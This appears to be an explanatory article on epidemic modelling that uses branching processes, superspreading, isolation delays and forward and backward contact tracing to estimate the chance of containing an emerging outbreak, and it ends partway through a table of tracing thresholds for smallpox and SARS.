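# The Probability of Containing an Emerging Outbreak by Early Isolation and Contact Tracing

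## How chains of infection grow or die out

An infection that reaches a new place doesn't always start an epidemic there. The first cases may happen to infect nobody, or health workers may find them in time. Containment means that every chain of infection ends before the infection takes hold. The basic methods are isolation, which means separating known or suspected cases from other people, and contact tracing, which means searching for the people they may already have infected. Both are used mainly in the first weeks of an outbreak, when cases are few enough to follow one by one and there may be no vaccine. When there are so few cases, chance also has a large effect on the outcome. Two cities could receive the same infection on the same day, respond equally well, and end up with four cases in one and an epidemic in the other. Epidemiologists therefore try to estimate the probability of containment,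 usually with a branching process, a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases.

Suppose a traveller, A, arrives with an infection to which nobody in the city is immune. Over the next week or so, A infects three people, B, C and D, who make up the first generation. B and C infect nobody, but D goes to a wedding and infects five people, who make up the second generation. The time from A's infection to D's is one generation interval. The four people whose infections have run their course (A, B, C and D) infected eight people between them, an average of two each. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people each case infects, taken over all the cases that could occur, when nobody is immune and no control measures are in force.

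With a health department at work, the same story goes differently. A falls ill and goes into isolation a few days later, after infecting B and D but before meeting C, so C is never infected. Contact tracers ask A for names. A remembers D, who still feels well and, as far as the tracers know, may not be infected. D goes into quarantine, the separation of an exposed person who has no symptoms, and misses the wedding. A has forgotten B, who sat nearby on a bus, but B infects nobody anyway. The chain ends, partly through the department's work and partly through luck. *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) models isolation in much the same way. The computer draws the number of people a case could infect, gives each infection a date, and drops those that fall after the case's isolation.

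The controlled reproduction number, Rc, is the average number of people one case infects once isolation and tracing are in force. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual aim of an intervention as getting the reproduction number below 1 and keeping it there, so that each generation of cases is on average smaller than the last. From here on, R means R0 when no measures are in force and Rc when they are.

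### The extinction equation

The probability that a chain ends depends on the whole offspring distribution, not only on its mean, R. This distribution gives the probability p₀ that a case infects nobody, the probability p₁ that it infects exactly one person, and so on.

Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case eventually dies out. If the first case infects nobody, the chain is already over. If it infects one person, the chain ends only if that person's own chain ends, which again has probability q. If it infects two, both of their chains must end, and because cases act independently in the model the probability is q × q. Adding up the possibilities gives

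q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

Replacing q with a variable s in the sum on the right gives the generating function of the offspring distribution, g(s). The equation is then q = g(q).

The equation q = g(q) always has the solution q = 1. If R is 1 or less, this is the only solution between 0 and 1 and the chain is certain to end, unless everybody infects exactly one person. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the true probability of extinction. An easy way to find it is to apply g repeatedly, starting from 0. The
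first result, g(0), is the chance that the first generation is empty, g(g(0)) is the chance that the second is empty, and the values rise towards q. Each step is a generation, but *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (Boudreau and St-Onge, 2026) reworks the method so that each step is a fixed period of calendar time, which is necessary for matching it to weekly case counts.

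If n infected people arrive separately, each starts a chain, and the place avoids an outbreak only if all of the chains die out, which has probability q^n.

The argument assumes that there are plenty of people left to infect, which is reasonable early in an outbreak but wrong later. When an infection runs its whole course in a finite population, the outcomes split into two groups. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 with an R0 of 2, and virtually all of them infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860. Establishment means growth into the upper group, or more exactly to a size from which the outbreak is very unlikely to die out by chance. The branching process predicts well how outbreaks divide between the two groups. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (2025), which calculates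 final sizes for finite populations, puts the chance of a small outbreak from two initial cases below 1% once R0 reaches 2.6. A branching process with Poisson offspring (explained below) gives 0.9% at that R0.

The assumption that chains are independent is less likely to hold. Twenty infected travellers may all end up in one crowded hospital, and a health department that loses track of one chain has fewer people to follow the others. In such cases, q^n is only a rough estimate of the probability that all n chains die out.

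### Unequal transmission

If every case were equally infectious and only luck decided how many people each one infected, the number infected per case would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. With an R of 2.5, about 8% of cases would infect nobody, and hardly any would infect ten.

Real transmission is often much more uneven. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, gave each case its own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution, and let chance vary the actual number around it. The two layers together make a negative binomial distribution, whose generating function is

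g(s) = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k)

The dispersion parameter k measures how unequal transmission is. When k is low, most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. As k grows, the distribution of infections per case approaches a Poisson distribution. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites a k of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS, two related coronavirus diseases, and about 0.1 for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. At a k of 0.1, roughly a tenth of cases cause 80% of new infections.

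Hellewell and colleagues used R = 2.5 and k = 0.16 as their baseline. With these values, g(0) = (1 + 2.5/0.16)^(−0.16), or about 0.64, so 64% of cases infect nobody. Applying g again gives 0.74, then 0.77, and the sequence settles at about 0.79. A single chain therefore dies out without intervention about 79% of the time. The table compares this result with those for two other offspring distributions with the same R.

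| Offspring distribution, R = 2.5 | A case infects nobody | A case infects 10 or more | One chain dies out | Five chains all die out | Twenty chains all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, k = 0.16 | 64% | 8% | 79% | 32% | 1% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 29% | 3.5% | 40% | 1% | about 1 in 90 million |
| Poisson | 8% | 0.03% | 11% | about 1 in 70,000 | practically never |

The table includes a row for k = 1 because a common formula tacitly assumes that value. When k = 1, the extinction equation has the solution q = 1/R, and the chance of a major epidemic from n cases is 1 − (1/R0)^n. Thompson and colleagues note that modellers use this formula widely, including in real time during outbreaks. For an infection whose transmission varies as much from case to case as that of SARS, the formula would put the chance of establishment from one case at 60%, whereas the negative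 binomial with k = 0.16 gives about 21%.

Inequality in how many people each case infects makes a chain more likely to die out. The average is fixed at 2.5, so if 8% of cases infect ten or more people each, a great many others must infect nobody. A chain with only one case ends if that case infects nobody. About four-fifths of the chains that die out in the k = 0.16 example end this way, at the first case.

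Because the average is fixed, the chains that survive when infection is uneven are also larger. In the third generation the mean number of cases is 2.5³, or 15.6, whatever the value of k. Under the Poisson distribution, 89% of chains still have somebody infected at that point, and these average about 17 cases in that generation. With k = 0.16, only 23% of chains are still going, and they average about 68. After that, both kinds grow by a factor of about 2.5 per generation. A health department that first notices a chain in the third generation therefore has about four times as many people to find when infection is uneven.

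R0 alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger from an imported case. An infection with an R of 1.5 and Poisson offspring has about a 58% chance of establishing itself from one case, compared with 21% for the uneven infection with an R of 2.5. *Beyond R0* similarly argues that an epidemic with a lower R0 can reach a larger final size if it spreads more evenly, because it is less likely to die out by chance.

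The protection from uneven transmission also weakens quickly as more cases arrive. *Epidemic Risk*, a tutorial for a software package on superspreading, gives an example with an R of 2.35 and a k of 0.5, in which the chance of a large outbreak rises from 42% with one introduction to 81% with three and 93% with five. A city with an international airport is likely to get repeated introductions, so it can't rely on chains dying out by chance as a town with one case might.

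The 79% is only as reliable as the estimate of k, which is uncertain. The same tutorial gives MERS a k of 0.4, not 0.26. A bigger problem is that the last cases in a recorded chain appear to have infected nobody, but may not have been followed up. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that leaving out these cases raises the estimates of k about tenfold, and gives SARS a median k of 0.87. Leaving them all out surely overcorrects, because many really did infect nobody. Still, with R held at 2.5, a k of 0.87 would cut the chance that one chain dies out from 79% to 43%, and the chance that all five chains die out from 32% to between 1% and 2%.

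Uneven transmission also affects how well control measures work. Lambert, Kucharski and Adam (2025), in *superspreading*, the manual for the same package, distinguish measures that make every case less infectious by the same factor from measures that stop some cases from infecting anyone without affecting the rest. Suppose R starts at 2.5 with a k of 0.16, and a measure lowers R to 1.5. If it makes every case 40% less infectious, one chain dies out about 90% of the time and twenty chains all die out 12% of the time. If it stops 40% of cases from infecting anyone, the figures are 94% and 29%. R is the same either way, but stopping some cases completely makes transmission more uneven, so chains die out more often. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found the same ranking in 2005. This is a point in favour of isolation, which is closer to stopping some cases completely, at least when it happens early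 enough to prevent most of a case's infections.

### What counts as contained

So far, "dies out" has meant that the infection eventually goes extinct, however long that takes. This definition is natural for the equation but awkward for a simulation, which has to stop at some point. Researchers who simulate outbreaks usually choose a criterion they can check, such as a period without new infections or a limit on the number of cases. Hellewell and colleagues counted an outbreak as controlled if it had no new infections between 12 and 16 weeks after the initial cases. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues counted a chain as contained if it stayed below 100 cases.

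An outbreak can count as contained under one definition but not another. For example, a simulated run might include two cases that infect dozens of people each, reach 140 total cases in week seven, and have its last infection in week ten. It would count as contained if the definition were extinction or no new infections in weeks 12 to 16, but not if it were a limit of 100 cases. A slower run, with 60 infections spread over three months and the last in week 14, would end in extinction and stay within the size limit, but it would not meet the requirement of no new infections in weeks 12 to 16.

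The meanings of "containment" are easy to confuse. In the superspreading package, a single command returns a "probability of containment". According to Lambert and colleagues, it computes the probability of eventual extinction by default, and applies a case limit (100 unless the user changes it) and an optional time limit only when the user asks for a simulation. *Epidemic Risk* uses the default setting but captions its graph as the chance of not exceeding 100 cases. Every curve in that graph has reached 1 by the point where control measures cut R from 3 to 0.9, which is correct for extinction but slightly too high for a limit of 100 cases. By the formula for total chain size in *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico*, a chain with an R of 0.9 and a k of 0.16 reaches 100 cases a little under 2% of the time. The error is small for one chain but would not be for twenty.

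In a real outbreak, health authorities cannot observe extinction directly; they see only a run of days without a detected case. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, treat detected cases more than 14 days apart as belonging to different outbreaks, but point out that transmission can continue through such a gap if some infections go undetected. A single continuing outbreak may therefore be counted as two, with the first wrongly recorded as contained.

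An outbreak that truly dies out can still do great harm. When plague struck the English village of Eyam in 1665 and 1666, the villagers closed themselves off from the outside. The disease died out there, but by most accounts it killed 250 to 260 of about 350 people. Thompson and colleagues use the episode to show that an outbreak's severity depends on how it is measured. The epidemic was severe by duration or total infections, but it might not have been by the number of beds needed at once, because model fits suggest that no more than about 30 people had the disease at any one time.

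Thompson and colleagues also worked out when the choice of definition matters. If R is well above 1, chains usually either die out early or grow very large, so most sensible definitions give similar results. The results differ more when R is close to 1, which is where isolation and tracing tend to put it.

### When Rc is below 1

If Rc is below 1, extinction is certain in the model, for any k and any number of initial cases. The average size of the nth generation from one case is Rc to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance that a generation contains any cases can't be larger than its average size, so it also shrinks towards zero.

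When Rc is below 1, every chain is sure to die out, and its average total size, counting the first case, is 1 + Rc + Rc² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − Rc). *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* contrasts a reproduction number of 0.1, for which the average outbreak is barely more than one case, with 0.9, for which it is ten. The average of ten is misleading when transmission is uneven. With an Rc of 0.9 and a k of 0.16, about 74% of chains consist of only the first case, and the rest average about 35 cases each. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) calls such self-limiting sequences stuttering chains and shows that both R0 and k can be estimated from the distribution of chain sizes, without detailed tracing of who infected whom.

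An outbreak that is mathematically certain to end can also last a long time. In the same example, a single chain has about a 1.7% chance of still producing new infections in its tenth generation, but with twenty chains the chance that at least one does rises to about 29%. If the generation interval is a week, the tenth generation comes ten weeks after the first infections. The twenty chains would produce 200 cases on average, and by a rough calculation they would exceed 100 about four times in ten. The outbreak is certain to end only if Rc stays below 1, and tracers may find it hard to keep it there after ten weeks of work.

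## Isolating cases: detection, delay and transmission before symptoms

Isolation lowers Rc by cutting short the time in which a case can infect others. Let p be the share of cases that go into isolation, and let f be the share of such a case's transmission that has already happened by then. Suppose for now that isolation is perfect and that the cases who go into it would otherwise have infected as many people as the rest. A case who stays at large infects R0 people on average, and a case who goes into isolation infects f × R0. Averaging over all cases gives

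Rc = (1 − p)R0 + p f R0 = R0[1 − p(1 − f)]

*Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain* (House, Hall and colleagues, 2010) assumes an R0 of 5, with 10% of transmission during the prodrome, the few days of fever before the rash. It also assumes that health workers isolate 90% of cases when the rash appears. The formula gives 5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.95, which the paper rounds to 1. About half of the remaining transmission occurs during the prodrome, and the other half occurs after the rash appears in the 10% of cases that are not isolated.

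Setting Rc below 1 and rearranging gives the condition for control:

p(1 − f) > 1 − 1/R0

The left side is the share of all transmission that isolation prevents, and the right side is the share it has to prevent. For an R0 of 2.5, the right side is 0.6. Isolating 80% of cases (p = 0.8) when 20% of their transmission has happened (f = 0.2) prevents 64%, which is enough. If 30% has happened, it prevents only 56% and Rc is 1.1. At this R0, isolation cannot control the infection if p is below 0.6, however quickly cases are isolated, or if f is above 0.4, even if every case is isolated.

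### How delay turns into transmission

The value of f depends on the isolation delay, which is the time from a case's first symptoms to isolation, and on when people with the infection are most infectious. Let b(τ) be the share of transmission that falls on each day τ after infection, and let Σ(τ) be the probability that a case who will eventually go into isolation is still at large on that day. Then

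f = ∫ b(τ) Σ(τ) dτ

Each day's transmission counts towards f in proportion to the cases not yet isolated. Σ combines the incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms) with the isolation delay, so a longer delay raises f or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a hypothetical infection has an R0 of 2.5. A fifth of its transmission happens before symptoms, 15%, 20% and 15% happen on the first, second and third days of illness, and the remaining 30% happens later. The table shows the resulting Rc.

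| Isolation delay | f | Rc if 60% of cases go into isolation | Rc if 80% do | Rc if 95% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 0.35 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 2 days | 0.55 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 3 days | 0.70 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.79 |

Whether a health department gains more from isolating cases faster or from finding more of them depends on its current coverage and delay. Because p and 1 − f multiply, the better change is the one that raises its own factor by the larger proportion. With 80% coverage and a two-day delay, saving a day raises 1 − f from 0.45 to 0.65, a 44% increase, and lowers Rc from 1.60 to 1.20. Finding every remaining case would raise p by only 25%, and Rc would still be 1.38. With 60% coverage and a one-day delay, finding more cases helps more: raising coverage to 80% lowers Rc from 1.53 to 1.20, while removing the delay lowers it only to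 1.30. Speed helps most when the department already finds most cases and much of the transmission happens in the days it could save. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control*, found a similar pattern for contact tracing: cutting the tracing time from 72 hours to 11 raised the highest controllable R0 from 1.36 to 3.10 when tracers missed 19% of contacts, but only from 1.09 to 1.28 when they missed 70%.

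The same delay before isolation allows much more transmission for some infections than for others. In Ebola patients, according to *Ebola Virus Outbreak Investigation, Sierra Leone, September 28–November 11, 2014*, the average amount of virus in the blood rose over the first three days of symptoms and was highest between days three and seven. If infectiousness follows the amount of virus, a patient isolated on day two still has most of their transmission ahead. There is far less time to isolate COVID-19 cases. In *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021) used parameters under which about 45% of transmission comes before symptoms, and about 75% comes before isolation if the delay is two days. With an R0 of 2.5, isolation alone can contain the outbreak only if f is below 0.4, so isolating people as soon as they fall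 ill can't be enough. With an R0 of 1.5, which they used to represent a population keeping its distance, isolating 85% of cases is enough if the delay is about a day or less.

### The limit that Fraser and colleagues found

Isolating every patient at the first symptom would still not prevent presymptomatic transmission, in which people infect others before they have symptoms, or transmission from people who never develop any. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, used θ for the share of transmission that happens in these two ways. Perfect isolation at first symptoms leaves a reproduction number of R0 × θ, so it can control an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, which means the average case infects fewer than one person while showing no symptoms.

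They estimated R0 and θ for four infections from published studies. The fourth column of the table follows from their values of θ.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could control (1/θ) | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | above 9 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | below 20% | above 5 | Isolating 90% of cases may not be enough, but adding effective tracing would be |
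| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 | Very hard to control, even with 90% quarantine and tracing |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | below 1.25 | Isolation and tracing would have done little early on |

SARS and HIV may have similar values of R0, but they are at opposite ends of the table because their values of θ differ. For HIV, "symptoms" means AIDS, which usually appears years after infection, and "isolation" means giving up the behaviour that spreads the virus. The smallpox figure depends on counting the rash as the first symptom. If patients stayed at home from the first day of fever, θ would be lower.

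The conclusion about influenza is less certain than the table suggests. The upper bound of 21 for R0 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and a strain spreading through a city could have a much lower R0. With an R0 of 1.8 and a θ of 40%, perfect isolation would leave an Rc of 0.72, below the threshold of 1 needed for control. The speed of the infection is a more convincing obstacle to isolation. Fraser and colleagues put the incubation period at two days and the infectious period at three to four, so somebody who falls ill at work and goes home that evening has already been through a good part of the infectious period.

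SARS is a weak test of the argument because health authorities had already contained it when Fraser and colleagues wrote. COVID-19 is a better one. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* notes that there were no reports of presymptomatic transmission in the 2003 SARS outbreak. It also notes that the COVID-19 virus does spread from people without symptoms, and that screening for symptoms could not contain it. Fraser and colleagues would have expected this difference to matter.

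How far COVID-19 was beyond control by isolation is harder to establish, because estimates of transmission before symptoms differ. In *The contribution of pre-symptomatic infection to the transmission dynamics of COVID-2019*, Liu, Funk and colleagues (2020) estimated from cases in Shenzhen, China, that only 23% of transmission came before symptoms when patients were isolated late or not at all. That is well under the 40% limit for an R0 of 2.5, while Scarabel and colleagues' 45% is over it. But even with the lower estimate, a health department would have to isolate practically every case within a day at that R0. Liu and colleagues calculated that isolation could still prevent about 60% of transmission if it began on the first day after symptoms started, 50% on the third day and less than 20% on the seventh.

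Estimates of θ also depend on when researchers collect the data. Isolation removes some of the transmission after symptoms, which raises the presymptomatic share of what remains. In Shenzhen, that share was 46% among cases under the city's active search, twice the share without it. Using 46% in the condition θ < 1/R0 would treat a partial success of isolation as proof that it couldn't work. In *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020) studied 212 early patients, most of them in China. The patients' average time from symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January 2020 to about 2 days by 22 January. That improvement would have brought R below 1 only if θ had started below 27% with an R0 of 2, or below 3% with an R0 of 3.

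*Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), still treats R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb but lists many factors they leave out. Two infections with the same R0 and θ can spread at very different speeds. A low θ is also of little use if symptoms are so mild or ordinary that nobody recognises them.

### Missed cases, late cases and leaks

So far, isolation has been perfect once it begins. In practice a patient at home may infect the family, and a patient in hospital may infect a nurse. Let ℓ be the share of the remaining transmission that leaks out in this way. The formula becomes

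Rc = R0[1 − p(1 − f)(1 − ℓ)]

The three failures often grouped together as "imperfect isolation" have different remedies. More testing, or persuading more people to come forward, raises p. Quicker results and shorter waits for a bed lower f, while protective equipment or somewhere to stay away from home lowers ℓ. Modest failures also add up quickly. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and a department isolates 80% of cases and blocks 80% of their remaining transmission. If 20% of those cases' transmission happens before isolation (f = 0.2), the department prevents only 51% of all transmission, and Rc is 1.22. If 80% happens before isolation (f = 0.8), Rc is 2.18, far too high for containment.

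Missed cases can do less harm than cases isolated late at the same Rc, because stopping some cases completely ends more chains of transmission than reducing every case's transmission equally. Suppose R0 is 2.5, with Poisson offspring. One health department isolates half of all cases before they infect anyone and misses the other half. Another finds every case, but only after half of its transmission has happened. Rc is 1.25 for both, but a single case has a 19% chance of leading to an established outbreak with the first department and a 37% chance with the second. Immediate isolation that let through half of every case's transmission would be as bad as the delay. This comparison understates the harm of missed cases, though, because it leaves out contact tracing, which can't start from a case that nobody has found.

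### Silent carriers

Some people never develop symptoms but can still infect others. For such an infection, it matters whether p counts people or transmission. Suppose a share a of infections are silent, and each silent carrier infects r times as many people as a case with symptoms. Silent carriers then account for a share w = ar/(ar + 1 − a) of transmission. If a share c of the cases with symptoms go into isolation,

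Rc = R0[1 − c(1 − w)(1 − f)]

*Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* assumes in its main scenario that 40% of infections are silent, and varies r from 0.25 to 0.90 because nobody had measured it well. If R0 is 2.5, f is 0.2 and every case with symptoms is isolated, then with an r of 0.25, silent carriers cause 14% of transmission and Rc is 0.79. With an r of 0.90, they cause 38% and Rc is 1.25. Setting p to 0.6, the share of people with symptoms, gives an Rc of 1.30 in both cases, which wrongly implies that the first outbreak is not under control. The original formula is correct only if p is the share of transmission that comes from the people who go into isolation.

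*The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* (Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020) provides a check on this reasoning, using a detailed simulation of 10,000 people with an R0 of 2.5. When 17.9% of infections were silent, they caused only 3.4% of transmission, because silent carriers in the model were much less infectious. Presymptomatic transmission made up another 48%, bringing the total to 51.4%. The formula therefore predicts that perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would leave an Rc of 2.5 × 0.514, or about 1.29. Immediate isolation also failed in the simulation, with more than 25% of the population infected on average.

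Moghadas and colleagues then simulated isolating some people without symptoms as well. Isolating 33% of them was needed to keep total infections below 1% of the population, while the formula suggests that 22% would bring Rc down to 1. Part of the gap is probably because isolated people could still meet up to three others a day. Keeping infections below 1% is also a stricter aim than an Rc just under 1.

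### When severe cases are easier to find

The simple formula assumes that p and f are independent of each other and of how infectious a case is. But very sick people come to a doctor's attention sooner, and may also infect more people. Suppose that 20% of cases are severe and infect 7.5 people each, while the mild ones infect 1.25 each, so that R0 is 2.5. Health workers isolate all the severe cases after 10% of their transmission and half of the mild cases after 50% of theirs. If every case counts equally, p is 0.6 and the formula gives an Rc of 1.55. Subtracting the infections that isolation prevents gives the true Rc, 0.90. The formula can also underestimate Rc. If severe cases stay in bed and infect only 1.25 people each, and mild cases cause the rest of the transmission so that R0 is still 2.5, the true Rc is 1.71.

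Modellers can deal with this by splitting cases into groups. *Effect of Ebola Progression on Transmission and Control in Liberia* (Yamin, Gertler and colleagues, 2014) separated patients who died from those who survived, and estimated an R0 of 2.36 for those who died, 0.66 for survivors and 1.73 overall. The patients who died were 63% of cases but caused 86% of transmission. Isolating three-quarters of them covers 47% of cases, who cause 65% of transmission. By the formula, control is possible if no more than about 35% of their transmission happens before isolation. If they were no more infectious than other patients, the limit would be 11%.

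In Yamin and colleagues' simulations, isolating 75% of these patients within four days of their first symptoms gave at least a 74% chance of elimination, defined as a reproduction number below 1. This would be difficult in practice because nobody can tell on the first day who will die, and patients in Liberia were taking about five days to reach hospital.

Severe cases don't always arrive sooner, either. *Clinical Features of and Risk Factors for Fatal Ebola Virus Disease* reports on 31 patients at a treatment centre in Sierra Leone. Those who died had far more virus in their blood at the first test, but their median time from symptoms to that test was 3.0 days, against 3.5 for survivors, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is small and excludes anyone who died before reaching the centre, but it is a reason not to assume that the most infectious patients will be admitted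 first.

*Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* (Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton, 2022) takes another approach and builds the link between infectiousness and symptoms into each simulated person. The more infectious a person is at a given moment, the more likely symptoms are to appear, so highly infectious people tend to develop symptoms sooner and are less likely to remain asymptomatic. The model adds up infections before and after symptoms separately, so p and f don't have to be independent. Isolation reduces only the infections after symptoms, so it can't bring R below the total from before symptoms.

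The timing of symptoms and infectiousness can also be linked, and for COVID-19 this link makes isolation look less effective. Hart, Maini and Thompson (2021), in *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset*, compared models using 191 pairs of people, one of whom had infected the other. A model that tied infectiousness to the onset of symptoms fitted the data much better than one that treated them as independent. Under the linked model, 65% of transmission from people who develop symptoms happens before their symptoms begin, and isolation one day after onset would prevent 23% of their transmission. The independent model's estimates were 49% and 38%. Some of the people in the data had probably fallen ill where isolation was already in force, which would make isolation look less effective than it is. But with an R0 of 2.5, isolation has to prevent 60% of transmission, far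 more than either model estimated.

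## Contact tracing: what it adds and when it comes too late

Isolation begins only after symptoms appear, so it can't prevent transmission before then. Contact tracing lets health workers act earlier by finding people who have been in contact with a case. If they reach these contacts soon enough, those who are infected spend their infectious days in quarantine, whether or not they ever develop symptoms.

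### The steps and their product

Tracing begins when health workers learn of a case, usually because someone with symptoms has come forward. A tracer asks this person whom they met on the days when they could have been infectious, and lists these contacts. A colleague may be reached with one phone call, but a stranger on a bus may be impossible to find. The contacts then go into quarantine, or carry on as normal while a health worker checks on them once or twice a day and isolates them if they fall ill. Tests can show which contacts are infected, and tracers then interview each of them as a new case.

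The tracing probability is the chance that tracers who know of a case find a given person it infected. If "find" means getting the person into quarantine or follow-up, four steps must succeed: the tracers interview the case, the case names the person, the tracers reach the person, and the person cooperates. The tracing probability is the product of the four success rates, each measured among people who got through the previous step. With 80% success at every step, it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Raising one step to 100% increases it only to 51%.

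Official figures for contact tracing often measure only one step. *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing* (Fyles, Fearon and colleagues, 2021) cites a 95% success rate for Public Health England early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but this is the share of identified contacts whom tracers reached. If cases named only 60% of the people they infected, tracers would reach 57% of those infected. If health workers know of only half of all infectors, a tracing probability of 41% means they trace about 20% of infections.

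Timing matters as much as coverage. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and health workers isolate 80% of untraced cases, after half of their transmission has happened. Isolation alone leaves an Rc of 1.50. The table shows Rc with tracing added, assuming that quarantine is perfect and tracers interview everyone they find. The calculation counts traced and untraced cases separately because missed cases aren't interviewed and so name no contacts. Rc is the factor by which the numbers of traced and untraced cases grow in each generation.

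| Share of a traced person's transmission that comes before quarantine | Rc if the tracing probability is 41% | Rc if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 1.32 |

In the bottom row, quarantine comes no sooner than isolation would have. Tracing still helps a little because it finds some people who would never have come forward.

### Forward, backward and iterative tracing

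In the earlier chain, A infects B, C and D, and D infects five wedding guests, here called E, F, G, H and I. E then infects J, and J infects K. The health department doesn't know about the chain until E falls ill.

Forward tracing looks for the people a case infected, as from E to J, while backward tracing looks for the person who infected the case, as from E to D. By the time tracers reach D, D may no longer be infecting anyone, but they can then trace forward from D to the other four guests.

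In single-step tracing, tracers quarantine the contacts of a case with symptoms but trace no further until one of those contacts falls ill. E's illness puts D and J in quarantine, but K and the other guests are not quarantined until J or D falls ill too. In iterative tracing, tracers test the contacts straight away and trace the contacts of anyone who is infected. J's test leads them to K, D's leads them to the guests and back to A, and A's leads them to B and C. Wang and colleagues rank four tracing schemes by strength. They judge the strongest, which repeats tracing in both directions without limit, too demanding to be practical.

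Backward tracing tends to find superspreading events because a person who infects many others can be traced from any of them. A infected three people and D infected five, so tracing back from a randomly chosen one of the eight leads to D with probability 5/8.

Endo, Leclerc and colleagues calculated in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission* (2021) that an infector found by backward tracing has infected 1 + R(1 + 1/k) people on average. With the earlier values of R = 2.5 and k = 0.16, that is about 19 people, compared with 2.5 for a random case. About 64% of these infectors have infected ten or more people, compared with 8% of all cases. In the team's simulations of COVID-19, adding backward tracing to forward tracing typically prevented two to three times as many cases as forward tracing alone. The team generously assumed that tracers could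 go back one generation, come forward two, and still reach people before they became infectious.

### Linked fates

The extinction equation q = g(q) depends on cases being independent, and tracing makes them dependent. When tracers find D, they learn of all the guests on the same day. The earlier that day comes, the less time every guest has to infect others.

Suppose D infects two people, and tracers find D early half of the time. Each person's chain of infections dies out with probability 0.9 if D is found early and 0.5 if D is found late, which averages 0.7. Both chains die out 53% of the time, the average of 0.9² and 0.5². This is higher than the 49% expected if the chains were independent, because both depend on when tracers find D. With backward tracing, that timing also depends on how many people D infects, since the more there are, the sooner one of them is likely to lead tracers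 to D.

For single-step tracing, Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, avoided this problem by sorting cases into types according to the number of unbroken traceable links leading back from each case. This number affects how soon tracers are likely to arrive from the case's infector. A case with j such links produces cases with j + 1 through traceable contacts and cases with none through untraceable ones. The average number of cases of each type that a case of each type produces forms a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number with tracing. For iterative tracing, they treated everyone joined by traceable contacts as a single cluster. Each untraceable infection starts a new cluster, so the epidemic becomes a branching process of clusters, and tracing controls the epidemic if each cluster starts fewer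 than one new cluster on average.

These methods give the threshold for control, but not the chance of extinction above it. *Stochastic epidemic models featuring contact tracing with delays* (Ball, Knock and O'Neill, 2015) recovers an extinction equation by following only the people whom nobody names. An unnamed person stays infectious for the full natural period, independently of other unnamed people. The "offspring" of an unnamed case are the unnamed people they infected, plus any unnamed people who descend from them through named ones. For example, if E infects and names J, and J infects K but doesn't name them, K counts as E's offspring. The numbers of offspring are independent from one unnamed case to the next, so the earlier extinction equation applies with their distribution in place of the original one. Their average is infinite if infection spreads faster than tracing, so that a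 cluster of named people can grow forever.

In one of the paper's examples, each case would infect two people on average. Tracers interview 80% of cases, who name half of the people they infected. The average tracing delay and the average latent period (the time from infection to becoming infectious) are each as long as the average infectious period. If infectious periods vary widely, the chance that a chain from one case dies out rises from 50% to 63% with tracing. If they are all the same length, it rises from 20% to 35%. (The paper swaps the 63% and 35%, which must be a mistake, since tracing would then lower the first chance from 50% to 35%.) The gains are modest for a system that interviews most cases, mainly because the delay is long and half of the names are missing.

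### Which infections tracing can control

Klinkenberg and colleagues asked what share of contacts tracers must find if health workers already isolate every case they detect. They assumed that nobody transmits after detection. For the human infections, they also assumed that detection comes on average 3.7 days after symptoms begin, as in the SARS epidemic. The table gives their results for single-step tracing, with the tolerable delays converted into days.

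| Infection | Average number infected before detection | Average time from infection to detection | Share of contacts tracers must find | Delay they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 3 | 19 days | about 67% | about 11 days |
| SARS | 1.5 | 7.5 days | below 33% | about 3 days |
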